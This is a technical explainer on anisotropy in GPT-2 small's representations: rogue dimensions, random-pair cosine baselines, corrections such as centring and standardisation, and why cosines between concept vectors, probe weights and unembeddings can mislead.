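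First, the baseline uses cosines between pairs of words, while the measure uses each word's cosine with the sentence mean. That mean includes the word itself, which raises the cosine. Ten states of equal length whose pairwise cosines are all 0 each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ with their mean. If their pairwise cosines were all 0.6, each would have a cosine of 0.80 with the mean. Subtracting a pairwise baseline would therefore leave 0.2 or 0.3 for unrelated words. Second, the definition includes the first word of the sentence. In GPT-2's middle layers that word's state can be thirty times longer than the others, so the sentence mean points mostly in its direction, and the measure mainly compares each word with the first one. Averaging the pairwise cosines within a sentence, excluding position 0, would avoid both problems.

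### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, in which coordinate $i$ contributes $x_i y_i / (\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert)$. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from an 85,000-token sample of Wikipedia articles, which they ran through the models in sequences of 128. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine was 0.885, and three coordinates contributed 76.3%, 13.1% and 7.8% of it. The other 765 coordinates together contributed about 0.025. If anisotropy were a property of the whole space, every coordinate would contribute a similar amount. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older models that give each word one fixed vector, had average cosines of only 0.10 to 0.13, and no coordinate dominated them.

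Timkey and van Schijndel call the dominant coordinates rogue dimensions. These coordinates have a mean far from zero, a very large variance, or both. A coordinate that is large but nearly constant adds about the same amount to every cosine, which raises the average but leaves the ranking of pairs intact. A coordinate that varies a lot can determine which pairs score high, even if its mean is zero and it contributes nothing to the average.

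To measure the second effect, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top contributors, recomputed the cosines and correlated them with the originals. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is the share of the variance in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates explain.

| GPT-2 small, layer | Average random-pair cosine | Share from the top three coordinates | $r^2$ with the top one removed | $r^2$ with the top three removed |
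|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting vectors) | 0.484 | 16% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.626 | 64% | 0.985 | 0.888 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 72% | 0.910 | 0.775 |
| 8 | 0.461 | 67% | 0.894 | 0.797 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 79% | 0.947 | 0.428 |
| 11 | 0.640 | 81% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| 12 | 0.885 | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |

In layer 12, removing the coordinate that supplies three quarters of the average similarity still leaves an $r^2$ of 0.819. Removing the next two as well lowers it to 0.232. The largest coordinate therefore mostly raises all the scores together, while the second and third do much more to determine which tokens look similar. In layers 1 to 8, removing the top three coordinates preserves most of the ranking, even though they supply around two thirds of the average. The share of the average that coordinates supply is therefore a poor predictor of how much removing them changes the ranking.

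Timkey and van Schijndel also report $r^2$ with five coordinates removed. For every layer of every transformer, removing five coordinates gives the same value, to the last digit, as removing three, although the two values differ for Word2Vec and GloVe. The paper doesn't explain the identical values, and a coding error seems possible, so the five-coordinate results need an independent check.

Switching to Euclidean distance does not solve the problem. In GPT-2's layer 9, the $r^2$ between distances before and after removing the three coordinates with the largest variance was only 0.002. The first token in each sequence probably explains much of this. In sequences of 128 tokens, about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token, and those pairs are so much further apart than the rest that they account for most of the variance in distance. Without them, the $r^2$ might be much higher.

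When Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of the highest-variance coordinates, first tokens and full stops often formed separate groups. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for pairs of tokens from other positions. The 0.623 is hard to reconcile with their own table, where the average over the same layers is 0.53. Pairs that include a first token are too rare to lower the average from 0.623 to 0.53, even if all their cosines were −1. The baseline for GPT-2's middle layers is therefore uncertain by 0.1 or more, so it is safer to measure it on your own text.

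### Deriving the average from a shared offset

A simple model explains why unrelated tokens have high cosines. Write each state in a layer as $x = m + d$, where $m$ is the layer's mean state and $d$ is the token's deviation from it. Let $M = \lVert m\rVert^2$ be the squared length of the mean and $S$ the average of $\lVert d\rVert^2$. For two independently chosen tokens, the deviations average to zero, so the terms that contain them vanish and

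$$\mathbb{E}[x\cdot y] = M, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2 = M + S$$

If the states have roughly equal lengths, dividing the first quantity by the second gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(x,y)] \approx \frac{M}{M+S}$$

The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula. If the mean is as long as the typical deviation, the average cosine is 0.5, whether the space has 10 dimensions or 768. By the same argument, coordinate $i$ contributes about $m_i^2/(M+S)$ to the average cosine, so its share of the average is its share of the mean's squared length.

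An exact version avoids the assumption about lengths by scaling every state to length 1 before averaging. The squared length of the average vector is then the expected cosine of two independent tokens. The random-pair baseline therefore measures only the strength of the direction that all the states share. It cannot detect a cloud of vectors that is centred on the origin but stretched along a line.

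*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) provides figures for testing the formula on GPT-2 small. The paper computes type centroids for the 1,000 most frequent vocabulary items in OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and averages them at each layer. The length of this overall mean grows from 2.4 in the starting vectors to 35 after the first block and 379 after the last. The average distance of a centroid from the overall mean is about 0.8 times the mean's length in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last layer.

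Using the squares of these ratios for $S/M$ gives

$$\frac{1}{1+0.8^2} \approx 0.61, \qquad \frac{1}{1+0.3^2} \approx 0.92$$

The first value is close to the 0.6 that Ethayarajh found in layers 2 to 8, and the second is close to the 0.885 that Timkey and van Schijndel found in layer 12. The formula gives 0.63 for layer 1, which matches the measured value in their table, but it overestimates the similarity in layer 8 (0.61 against a measured 0.46) and layer 11 (0.82 against 0.64).

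These inputs should make the formula's values too high. A centroid averages away the differences between occurrences of a word, so centroids are less scattered than individual tokens. Squaring an average distance also gives a smaller number than averaging the squared distances. The samples differ too, because each of the 1,000 items counts once among the centroids, while commas and "the" make up much of a random sample of tokens.

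The two papers probably measured different vectors in layer 12. A mean of length 379 fits the raw output of block 12, where individual states have lengths of roughly 440. Timkey and van Schijndel used the Hugging Face library, which returns the last layer after the final LayerNorm. The agreement between 0.92 and 0.885 therefore supports the offset explanation only approximately and doesn't test it precisely.

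### Why subtracting the baseline is not enough

The same model shows what an offset does to self-similarity. Split each token's deviation into a part that all occurrences of the word share, with variance $T$ between words, and a part that depends on context, with variance $W$ within a word. Two occurrences of the same word then have an expected cosine of about $(M+T)/(M+T+W)$. Subtracting the baseline, $M/(M+T+W)$, gives

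$$\text{adjusted self-similarity} \approx \frac{T}{M+T+W}$$

Subtracting the baseline still leaves the offset $M$ in the denominator. Suppose word identity and context contribute equally, with $T = W = 1$. Without an offset, the adjusted self-similarity is 0.5. With $M = 18$, the baseline is 0.90, the raw self-similarity is 0.95 and the adjusted value is 0.05, although $T$ and $W$ are unchanged. A large offset could therefore explain a value near 0 in GPT-2's last layer, even if word identity still accounted for half of the variance.

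Dividing the adjusted value by one minus the baseline removes the offset and recovers $T/(T+W)$, which is 0.5 in both cases. Centring the states before computing the cosines has nearly the same effect. Neither step helps if a few coordinates dominate $T$ or $W$.

Adler and colleagues estimated $T/(T+W)$ directly, as the share of variance that token type explains. For GPT-2's starting vectors, the raw share was 0.40. It rose to 0.90 when they computed the share separately for each coordinate and took the average, which gives every coordinate equal weight. The raw share is lower because a few high-variance coordinates differ between occurrences of the same token, and in the starting vectors only position can cause that difference.

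The equal-weight share fell to about 0.25 by layer 11, so context accounts for more of the variation in deeper layers, as Ethayarajh concluded. The extreme result for the last layer seems much less reliable, because when Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the self-similarity measurement without the top five coordinates, occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random words in every layer. The equal-weight share may also be higher for words in general, since the 0.25 comes from the 1,000 most frequent items, which include the function words that vary most with context.

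### Correcting the measurement

Researchers have tried four main corrections.

*Centring* removes the offset and brings the average random-pair cosine to about 0.

*Removing top components* means centring the states, finding their leading principal components, and subtracting each state's projection onto them. A common rule of thumb is to remove one component per 100 dimensions, which gives 7 for GPT-2 small.

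*Standardisation* also starts with centring, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over the data:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - m_i}{\sigma_i}$$

*Rank correlation* replaces the 768 values in each state with their ranks, from 1 to 768, and correlates the ranks of two states. Even an extreme value gets only the top rank, one above the next largest value. The method needs no statistics from other tokens, but a coordinate with the top rank in every state still makes all the states look slightly more alike.

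Timkey and van Schijndel tested all four against human judgements. They used four published datasets of word pairs, in which each pair has a similarity rating averaged over several people. They averaged each word's states over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, which left 1,894 words and 4,577 pairs. Then they measured how well the cosine ranking of the pairs agreed with the human ranking.

| Correction | Result in GPT-2's last layer | Does rotating the axes change it? |
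|---|---|---|
| Centring | No substantial gain | No |
| Removing top components | No significant gain, however many they removed | No |
| Rank correlation | Clear gain | Yes |
| Standardisation | Clear gain; the most successful method overall | Yes |

Centring fails in the last layer because it changes the means of the rogue dimensions but not their variances. Suppose three coordinates have a standard deviation of 30 after centring and the other 765 have a standard deviation of 1. The three account for $2700/(2700+765)$, or 78%, of the average squared length, compared with 0.4% after standardisation. With centring alone, the mean cosine is 0, but the score for any particular pair still depends mainly on those three coordinates. A random-pair average near 0 is therefore not enough to show that a correction has worked. Repeating the $r^2$ test on the corrected states is a better check.

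The failure of component removal is harder to explain, since the leading components should capture coordinates with very high variance. Removal may fail because these components also contain useful information about the words, which removal deletes but standardisation only scales down. Timkey and van Schijndel do not establish the reason.

The two successful methods both work on individual coordinates. They probably succeed because GPT-2's extreme values line up with single coordinates. They could do worse on a model whose dominant directions each combine many coordinates.

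Standardisation also amplifies coordinates that hardly vary, whether or not they contain anything useful. Timkey and van Schijndel found no consistent benefit from it in BERT's early layers. Adler and colleagues found that giving every coordinate equal weight in the fifth block of Gemma-2, a newer Google model, lowered the share of variance explained by token type from 0.52 to 0.32. The high-variance coordinates there distinguish words, so reducing their weight discards information.

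First tokens can also distort the standard deviations. If a coordinate is 3,000 at the first of 1,024 tokens and near 0 elsewhere, its standard deviation is about 94. Dividing by 94 shrinks a difference of 10 between ordinary tokens to about 0.1, so the coordinate contributes almost nothing to the comparison. The means and standard deviations should therefore be computed without position 0.

The evidence for removing components is more favourable on sentences. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, used GPT-2's states to rate the similarity of sentence pairs. On a standard benchmark, the rank correlation with human ratings, times 100, was 24.8 for the raw states and 55.7 after they removed the top components. Grouping the states into clusters and removing each cluster's own top components raised it to 62.3. They chose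 how many components to remove for each model using the benchmark's development set. These results show that the method does not always fail on GPT-2, but they need not conflict with those of Timkey and van Schijndel, who used a different task and settings.

Both tests measure similarity of meaning, and a correction that raises their scores may remove other information. Rajaee and Pilehvar measured distances between occurrences of verbs with several senses. In GPT-2, two occurrences with the same tense but different meanings were on average closer (48.2) than two with the same meaning but different tenses (50.9). After they removed the top components, these distances were 9.53 and 9.49, so the effect of tense had nearly vanished. This helps when studying word senses but is a serious loss when studying tense.

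Adler and colleagues predicted the type centroids at each layer from the average attention between pairs of vocabulary items. To score the predictions, they subtracted the mean of the predicted centroids from each prediction and the mean of the true centroids from each true one, then took the cosine between each prediction and its target. This score, which they call the centred cosine, averaged 0.91 over GPT-2's layers. Without centring, the shared offset would have given almost any prediction a high score. For comparison, they report 0.80 from running each item through the model with only a beginning marker before it. The improvement from 0.80 to 0.91 is more informative than the 0.91 alone, because even a method that uses very little information can have a high centred cosine.

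### Is anisotropy global or due to a few coordinates?

Ethayarajh described GPT-2's states as occupying a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing five coordinates lowered the average cosine similarity to 0.25 or less in every layer of all four models they tested, and concluded that anisotropy is not a global property of the space.

The choice of coordinate axes explains much of this disagreement. Rotating GPT-2's 768-dimensional space would leave every cosine unchanged but spread the three rogue dimensions over all the coordinates, so a split by coordinate would make anisotropy look like a property of the whole space. The states would still share a direction. In GPT-2's upper layers, this direction lies close to a few coordinate axes. In the starting vectors, the average cosine is already 0.48, but the top three coordinates supply only 16% of it, so the shared direction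 is not close to a few axes. The claim that a few coordinates cause anisotropy is therefore well supported for the last layer but wrong for the first.

Rajaee and Pilehvar raise a different objection, which is that the average cosine is a poor measure of anisotropy. After they centred each cluster of GPT-2's states, random pairs had an average cosine near 0, yet the states still lay along a line in their plot. They preferred a measure that uses the eigenvectors $u$ of $W^{\top}W$, where the rows of $W$ are the states $w_i$:

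$$I = \frac{\min_u F(u)}{\max_u F(u)}, \qquad F(u) = \sum_i e^{u\cdot w_i}$$

The value is close to 1 if the states are spread evenly. For GPT-2, it was about $10^{-174}$ before centring and fell to about $10^{-220}$ after ordinary centring. Grouping the states into 20 clusters and centring each cluster separately gave 0.26 for BERT and 0.60 for RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, but still only about $10^{-47}$ for GPT-2.

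These tiny numbers don't reliably measure the degree of anisotropy, because the exponential makes $I$ extremely sensitive to the length of the states. A single state whose dot product with one eigenvector is 400 is enough to produce a value near $10^{-174}$. Multiplying all the states by 10 would change $I$ enormously without changing any direction. The objection is still sound, since the average cosine detects only a shared mean.

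*Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (Bihani and Rayz, 2021) provides further evidence of stretching. The top ten principal components held up to 97% of the variance in GPT-2, compared with 17 to 24% in BERT. Most of GPT-2's share was in the first component, especially in layers 3 to 8. The first token's hidden state has an abnormally large norm in those layers, so one or two tokens per text could account for much of the result. Repeating the analysis without position 0 would show how far ordinary tokens are stretched.

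### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

Ethayarajh found higher average cosines in nearly all the contextual layers than in the input layers, and suggested that anisotropy is inherent to contextualisation or at least a by-product of it. The question remains open, and two papers from 2024 make conflicting claims in their titles: *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, by Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, and *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, by Machina and Mercer.

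*Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (Su and Collier, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that GPT-2 small is unusual. They tested 38 language models, from 117 million to 30 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text in 16 languages. Their isotropy score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the final-layer hidden states of tokens in the same text.

| Model | Isotropy score | Implied average cosine |
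|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 0.75 | 0.25 |

GPT-Neo (EleutherAI) and OPT (Meta) are open models in the same general style as GPT-2. Every model except GPT-2 small and medium scored above 0.5, including models for other languages that are the same size as GPT-2 small. So neither size alone nor the basic transformer design explains why GPT-2 small and medium scored lower.

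Su and Collier describe the high-scoring models as isotropic, but they are only relatively so. An average cosine of 0.28 is far from the 0 that evenly spread directions would give. By the offset formula, the mean's squared length is then about 0.4 times the scatter, compared with 9 times in GPT-2 small. None of the 38 models scored above 0.83. The data are consistent with a moderate offset being common to transformers and an extreme one being limited to a few trained models, so whether anisotropy is common to transformers depends on how much anisotropy is meant.

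The table also covers only the last layer, so a researcher can't infer from it that GPT-2 large is isotropic in every layer. In the intermediate layers, GPT-Neo's isotropy scores were generally lower than GPT-2's, and the smaller OPT models scored higher than the larger ones.

Su and Collier do not settle the cause, but suggest training data, initialisation and optimisation as candidates. The matrices that write to the residual stream also grow much more with depth in GPT-2 small and medium than in large and XL, but it is unknown whether this is related to the offset. Whatever the cause, a cosine threshold from one size should not carry over to another, because a cosine of 0.6 between final states is twice the baseline in GPT-2 large but well below the baseline in GPT-2 small.

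### Are rogue dimensions idle?

If a coordinate dominates cosine similarity but hardly affects the model's predictions, cosine similarity is a poor guide to what the model computes. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers. They measured the change in the next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

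$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

Here $P$ is the original distribution over the vocabulary and $Q$ is the distribution after the change. They averaged this over 10,000 predictions on Wikipedia text. In GPT-2's last layer, the three coordinates that contribute 97% of the average cosine had a negligible share of the total effect on predictions. Still, removing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than removing an ordinary dimension. These coordinates therefore do affect predictions, but their share of the effect is far smaller than their share of the cosine.

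The final softmax may explain why a huge coordinate can matter so little. Setting coordinate $i$ of the last state to zero changes the score of token $j$ by $-E_{ji}\,x_i$, where $E$ is the embedding table. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output. So if column $i$ of $E$ holds nearly the same value for every token, zeroing even a very large $x_i$ leaves the probabilities almost unchanged.

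The experiment doesn't rule out that rogue dimensions affect the rest of the network. No attention layer follows layer 12, so a test there can't detect an effect on attention. In earlier blocks, scaling coordinate 447 at the first position clearly changed how much attention that token received. The method also misses an indirect effect. Timkey and van Schijndel removed a coordinate by setting its LayerNorm gain and offset to zero, but LayerNorm applies these after dividing by the standard deviation. By then the coordinate's large value has already shrunk all the others, and the test doesn't undo that.

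Adler and colleagues found signs that this indirect effect matters. Their layer-by-layer predictions of GPT-2's type centroids had a centred cosine of 0.76 in the last layer. The cosine rose to 0.84 when they fixed, at their measured values, the ten coordinates whose typical size exceeded 15 times the median in at least one layer. Their explanation is that a small relative error in a very large coordinate changes the standard deviation, and LayerNorm then passes the error on to every other coordinate. This is evidence about a simplified model of GPT-2, but GPT-2 itself uses the same LayerNorm calculation.

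The two sets of results are compatible. Rogue dimensions can set the scale of the other coordinates and help direct attention to the first token, yet carry little information about which word should come next. It is reasonable to reduce their weight when comparing the meanings of two ordinary tokens, but standardising them away when studying attention or LayerNorm would remove part of the mechanism.

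## Comparing directions and output vectors by their angle

Many published cosines compare two directions instead of two token states. A direction can be a concept vector, such as the average hidden state over positive reviews minus the average over negative ones. It can also be the weights of a probe, or a token's unembedding, which is the row of GPT-2's embedding table that scores the token at the output. Subtracting one average from another cancels the offset that all hidden states share, so unrelated concept vectors should have cosines near 0, not the 0.6 or 0.9 typical of token states. How far from 0 counts as high depends on the data. A further problem with unembeddings is that the angles between them can change while every prediction stays the same.

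### What chance produces

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for 768 dimensions. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can assume the first lies along coordinate 1. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector after scaling it to length 1. That coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages $1/d$, which gives the standard deviation. A cosine of 0.2 is 5.5 standard deviations from 0, and random pairs would produce one at least that far from 0 only a few times in 100 million.

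When a direction is compared with all 50,257 token vectors and only the closest is reported, the cosine must be larger to be meaningful than it would be for a single comparison. The largest of 50,257 random cosines is typically about 0.15, so a nearest token at 0.15 is not by itself evidence that the direction and the token are related.

Real concept vectors also don't spread evenly over 768 dimensions. If the vectors have mean zero and variance $\lambda_i$ along principal component $i$, the standard deviation of their cosine is roughly

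$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

With equal variance in 20 dimensions and none elsewhere, the standard deviation of the cosine between random pairs is $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$, and nearly 40% of pairs would have a cosine above 0.2 or below −0.2. The standard deviation may be larger in GPT-2. Bihani and Rayz report as much as 97% of the variance in ten components, which gives a standard deviation of at least 0.31, though the first token may inflate the 97% figure.

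With a shuffle test, the researcher doesn't have to guess the number of dimensions. They reassign the labels at random, recompute both concept vectors, take their cosine, and repeat this a thousand times. The shuffled vectors have the same uneven variance as the real data, so the spread of their cosines is the right baseline.

Vectors that share a reference group need a different baseline. "French minus English" and "German minus English" both subtract the English average. If the three averages are orthogonal and equally long, the two vectors still have a cosine of 0.5.

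Rows of an embedding table usually share an offset too. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) finds that most cosines between input embeddings are positive in almost all the models it covers. In xlm-roberta-base, which has 768 dimensions like GPT-2 small, the average cosine is 0.196 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so a cosine of 0.2 between two tokens is ordinary in that model.

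Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, uses the mean plus two standard deviations as a rough threshold for a meaningful similarity between two token embeddings. The threshold is 0.42 for Gemma 3 270M, 0.36 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 0.06 for TinyLlama 1.1B, so it varies sevenfold even among models of about GPT-2's size. Guha's table doesn't include GPT-2.

### Concept vectors and probe weights

Two vectors for the same concept can have a low cosine because researchers obtained them by different methods. Suppose a concept raises coordinate 1 by 10 and coordinate 2 by 1, and that within each class the two coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The difference of means is (10, 1). The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance, so its weights are proportional to (10/100, 1/1) = (0.1, 1). The cosine between the two is

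$$\frac{10 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 1}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{1.01}} = \frac{2}{10.1} \approx 0.20$$

Dividing coordinate 1 by 10 turns the difference of means into (1, 1). The probe's weight on that coordinate must be multiplied by 10 to keep the output the same, so the weights also become (1, 1) and the cosine becomes 1. GPT-2's rogue dimensions are noisy coordinates like this one, so a cosine of 0.2 between a probe and a difference of means would be weak evidence that they detect different things.

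Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give the general rule in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If an invertible matrix $A$ changes the coordinates of the hidden states, a concept vector $v$ becomes $Av$, while probe weights $w$ become $A^{-\top}w$. The two transformations are the same when $A$ is a rotation, but not when it stretches the space. Software stores both vectors as lists of 768 numbers, so they look like the same kind of object. A researcher can compare them by cosine after choosing a scale for the coordinates, but the result depends partly on that choice. Adding probe weights to a hidden state, as if they were a concept vector, also assumes that their length is meaningful.

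### Unembeddings and the freedom to shift them

GPT-2's output probabilities depend on the dot products between the final state and the unembeddings. In *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026), Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosine between two unembeddings gives no information about those probabilities. For any two unembeddings in a softmax model, there are two other models that give the same output probabilities for every input, one in which the cosine between those unembeddings is 1 and one in which it is −1.

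The proof uses a shift. Adding the same vector $c$ to every unembedding $u_j$ changes the scores for a final state $h$ to

$$(u_j + c)\cdot h = u_j \cdot h + c \cdot h$$

Adding the same vector to every token's output vector changes every logit by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. The angles between output vectors do change, because the addition is equivalent to moving the origin. Two different output vectors have a cosine of −1 if the origin is halfway between them, and 1 if it is on the line through them but beyond either end.

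Take a vocabulary of two tokens with unembeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a final state of (2, 1).

| Vector added to both | Token a | Token b | Cosine | Scores | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 and 1 | 0.73 |
| (10, 10) | (11, 10) | (10, 11) | 0.995 | 32 and 31 | 0.73 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.73 |
| (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) | 1 | −1 and −2 | 0.73 |

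A shift like this occurs in trained models such as GPT-Neo, whose embeddings have a large constant offset that makes the raw cosines between them nearly useless. Subtracting the average embedding makes them look normal again.

Nielsen (2026) points out in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* that centring the unembeddings removes the freedom to shift them. Even then, their cosines aren't a guide to the probabilities. For example, adding a third token at (−1, −1) makes the three unembeddings average zero. Tokens a and b are at right angles, but for a final state of (5, 5) they score 5 each and the third token scores −10, so a and b each get almost exactly half the probability. Nielsen also shows that fixing the length of the vectors doesn't guarantee that the cosines reflect the probabilities.

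Even after centring, the output vectors can be stretched without changing the scores, provided the final state is shrunk to match. Stretching the diagonal direction (1, 1) threefold moves the three tokens to (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−3, −3), which still average zero. Shrinking the final state (2, 1) threefold along the same diagonal gives (1, 0). The scores remain 2, 1 and −3, but the cosine between a and b rises from 0 to 0.8. For this reason, Nielsen, Marconato and others argued in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that a measure of similarity should ignore any transformation that leaves the model's distribution unchanged, which plain cosine similarity between unembeddings does not do.

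### Where cosines of output vectors do carry information

The result depends on the softmax. Word2Vec's training instead uses a sigmoid, which gives each label its own yes-or-no probability. According to Nielsen and Grivas, the pairwise cosines then determine which combinations of labels the model can turn on together. A label is on when its vector's dot product with the state is positive, so moving the origin can change which labels are on.

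In a softmax model, token $j$ ranks above token $k$ when $h \cdot (u_j - u_k)$ is positive. Rankings therefore depend only on differences between unembeddings, and adding the same vector to every unembedding doesn't change them. Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosines between all such differences, rather than between the unembeddings themselves, determine which rankings the model can produce.

The pairwise cosines between output vectors do not determine which tokens can rank first. Suppose three tokens have output vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The third token's score is always the average of the other two, so it can never rank first alone. Moving its vector to (2, 2) leaves all three pairwise cosines unchanged, but the token now ranks first for a final state of (1, 1). The move does change the angle between differences of output vectors. The cosine between the step from the first vector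 to the third and the step from the third to the second falls from 1 to 0.

For GPT-2, this is a reason to compare "are minus is" with "were minus was" rather than "are" with "were". Comparing differences only partly fixes the problem, because stretching the space still changes the angles between them without changing any ranking.

### Learned embeddings and the effect of training

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found that vectors in recommender systems can be stretched in the same way. They studied a linear model that gives each user and each item a vector and uses the dot product to predict what a user will choose. Multiplying one coordinate of all the user vectors by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of all the item vectors by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged.

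Whether this makes the cosines arbitrary depends on the regularisation, the penalty that keeps the weights small during training. If the penalty applies to the product of the two matrices, every such rescaling fits equally well. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted rescaling of a fitted model gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0, and another gives quite different values. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as weight decay does, only rotations are still permitted. Rotations don't change the cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of meaning.

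In a simulation, 20,000 users chose among 1,000 items in five clusters. Three reasonable rescalings of the 50-dimensional vectors fitted to this data gave very different patterns of cosine similarity between items.

*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) had already made the point about word vectors, and *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) notes that a squared penalty on the weights reduces the freedom in Word2Vec-type models to rotations. This helps explain why cosines often work in practice. Training can consistently settle on one of many solutions that give the same predictions. The cosine then reflects the optimiser and the penalty as well as the data. Steck and colleagues do not prove any results for deep networks, but they expect similar or larger problems there because different layers may be regularised differently.

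One proposed remedy is to compare predictions instead of embeddings. In GPT-2, this means recording the scores of two tokens at many positions, subtracting the average score over the vocabulary at each position, and correlating the two lists. Neither a shift nor a stretch affects the result, but the choice of text does, so the researcher has to report which text was used.

### What carries over to GPT-2

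The shift argument applies in full to GPT-2, even though the model uses one table, $E$, for both its input embeddings and its output vectors. Adding $c$ to every row of $E$ leaves the output softmax unchanged but also adds $c$ to every starting vector. Each starting vector also includes a row of the position table, $P$, so subtracting $c$ from every row of $P$ cancels the change exactly. This cancellation wouldn't work the same way in a model with a shared table and no position vectors.

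The stretch does not carry over because it would change each token's starting vector differently, and no change to $P$ could compensate for that. Stretching the whole residual stream to match would fail at the first LayerNorm, which would divide the states by different factors because the stretch lengthens some more than others. The weight matrix that follows could reverse the stretch but not those token-specific factors. To avoid this problem, a linear change to the whole stream can only rotate it or rescale it uniformly, and neither changes cosine similarity.

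One exception is an equal offset in all coordinates, which LayerNorm removes. Adding 1,000 to every entry of $P$ would leave the output unchanged but bring the raw cosine between any two hidden states close to 1. Subtracting each state's own coordinate mean before taking cosines prevents this.

Comparing residual-stream states in the middle layers by angle is therefore better justified than comparing unembeddings that way. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) provides some practical support from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a few active directions out of a large learned set. The usual version scores each direction by its dot product with the state, which gives long states high scores for every direction. When the dot product was replaced with a learned blend of cosine and length, training could have returned to the plain dot product but never did.

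An attention head in GPT-2 small compares 64-dimensional queries and keys by their dot product, so any invertible matrix applied to the queries can be offset by applying its inverse transpose to the keys. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles and lengths measured among the keys alone are not properties of the function the model computes. They apply this to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding cached keys according to their cosines. Two networks with identical outputs could discard different tokens under that rule. The unusually short first-token keys that Gu and colleagues found also depend on the particular trained weights, and an equivalent network could have long ones.

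The angles between GPT-2's unembeddings are facts about the weights researchers have and study. Yao and colleagues accept this but say that anyone who wants to draw a broader conclusion has to show that the angles stay stable across random seeds and training runs. That seems fair, and showing it requires more than a single download of GPT-2.

### The causal inner product

Another response is to choose a better way of measuring angles. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, replace the ordinary dot product with one designed to respect the structure of language. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as the language of a word (English or French) can vary separately from its gender (male or female). Their causal inner product is one under which the vectors for causally separable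 concepts are at right angles. In practice they use

$$\langle x, y\rangle_C = x^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,y$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. This is the same as whitening the unembeddings, which means rescaling them along their principal components until they vary equally in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products. To estimate a concept's direction, Park and colleagues average the differences between the unembeddings of word pairs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen".

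*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the method as a change of coordinates that subtracts a constant vector from the unembeddings, multiplies the results by a matrix $A$, and multiplies the final states by $A^{-\top}$. The output probabilities are the same for every choice of the constant vector and $A$, so choosing them requires an assumption beyond the model's behaviour.

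Park and colleagues assume that causally separable concepts are statistically independent for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. This is doubtful for GPT-2's vocabulary, because a uniform draw gives each fragment, capitalised variant and rare name the same probability as "the". For example, capitalisation and being a name can vary separately in a text, but they are correlated in the token list. Independence also narrows the choice of inner product but leaves more than one candidate, and Park and colleagues choose the simplest.

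The method solves the problem that Nielsen and Grivas describe. Shifting the unembeddings has no effect on $\Sigma$ or on the differences between unembeddings, and stretching them changes $\Sigma$ in a way that cancels the stretch's effect on the cosine. In the example with tokens at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), the cosine of a and b under the causal inner product is −0.5 both before and after the threefold stretch, which moved the ordinary cosine from 0 to 0.8.

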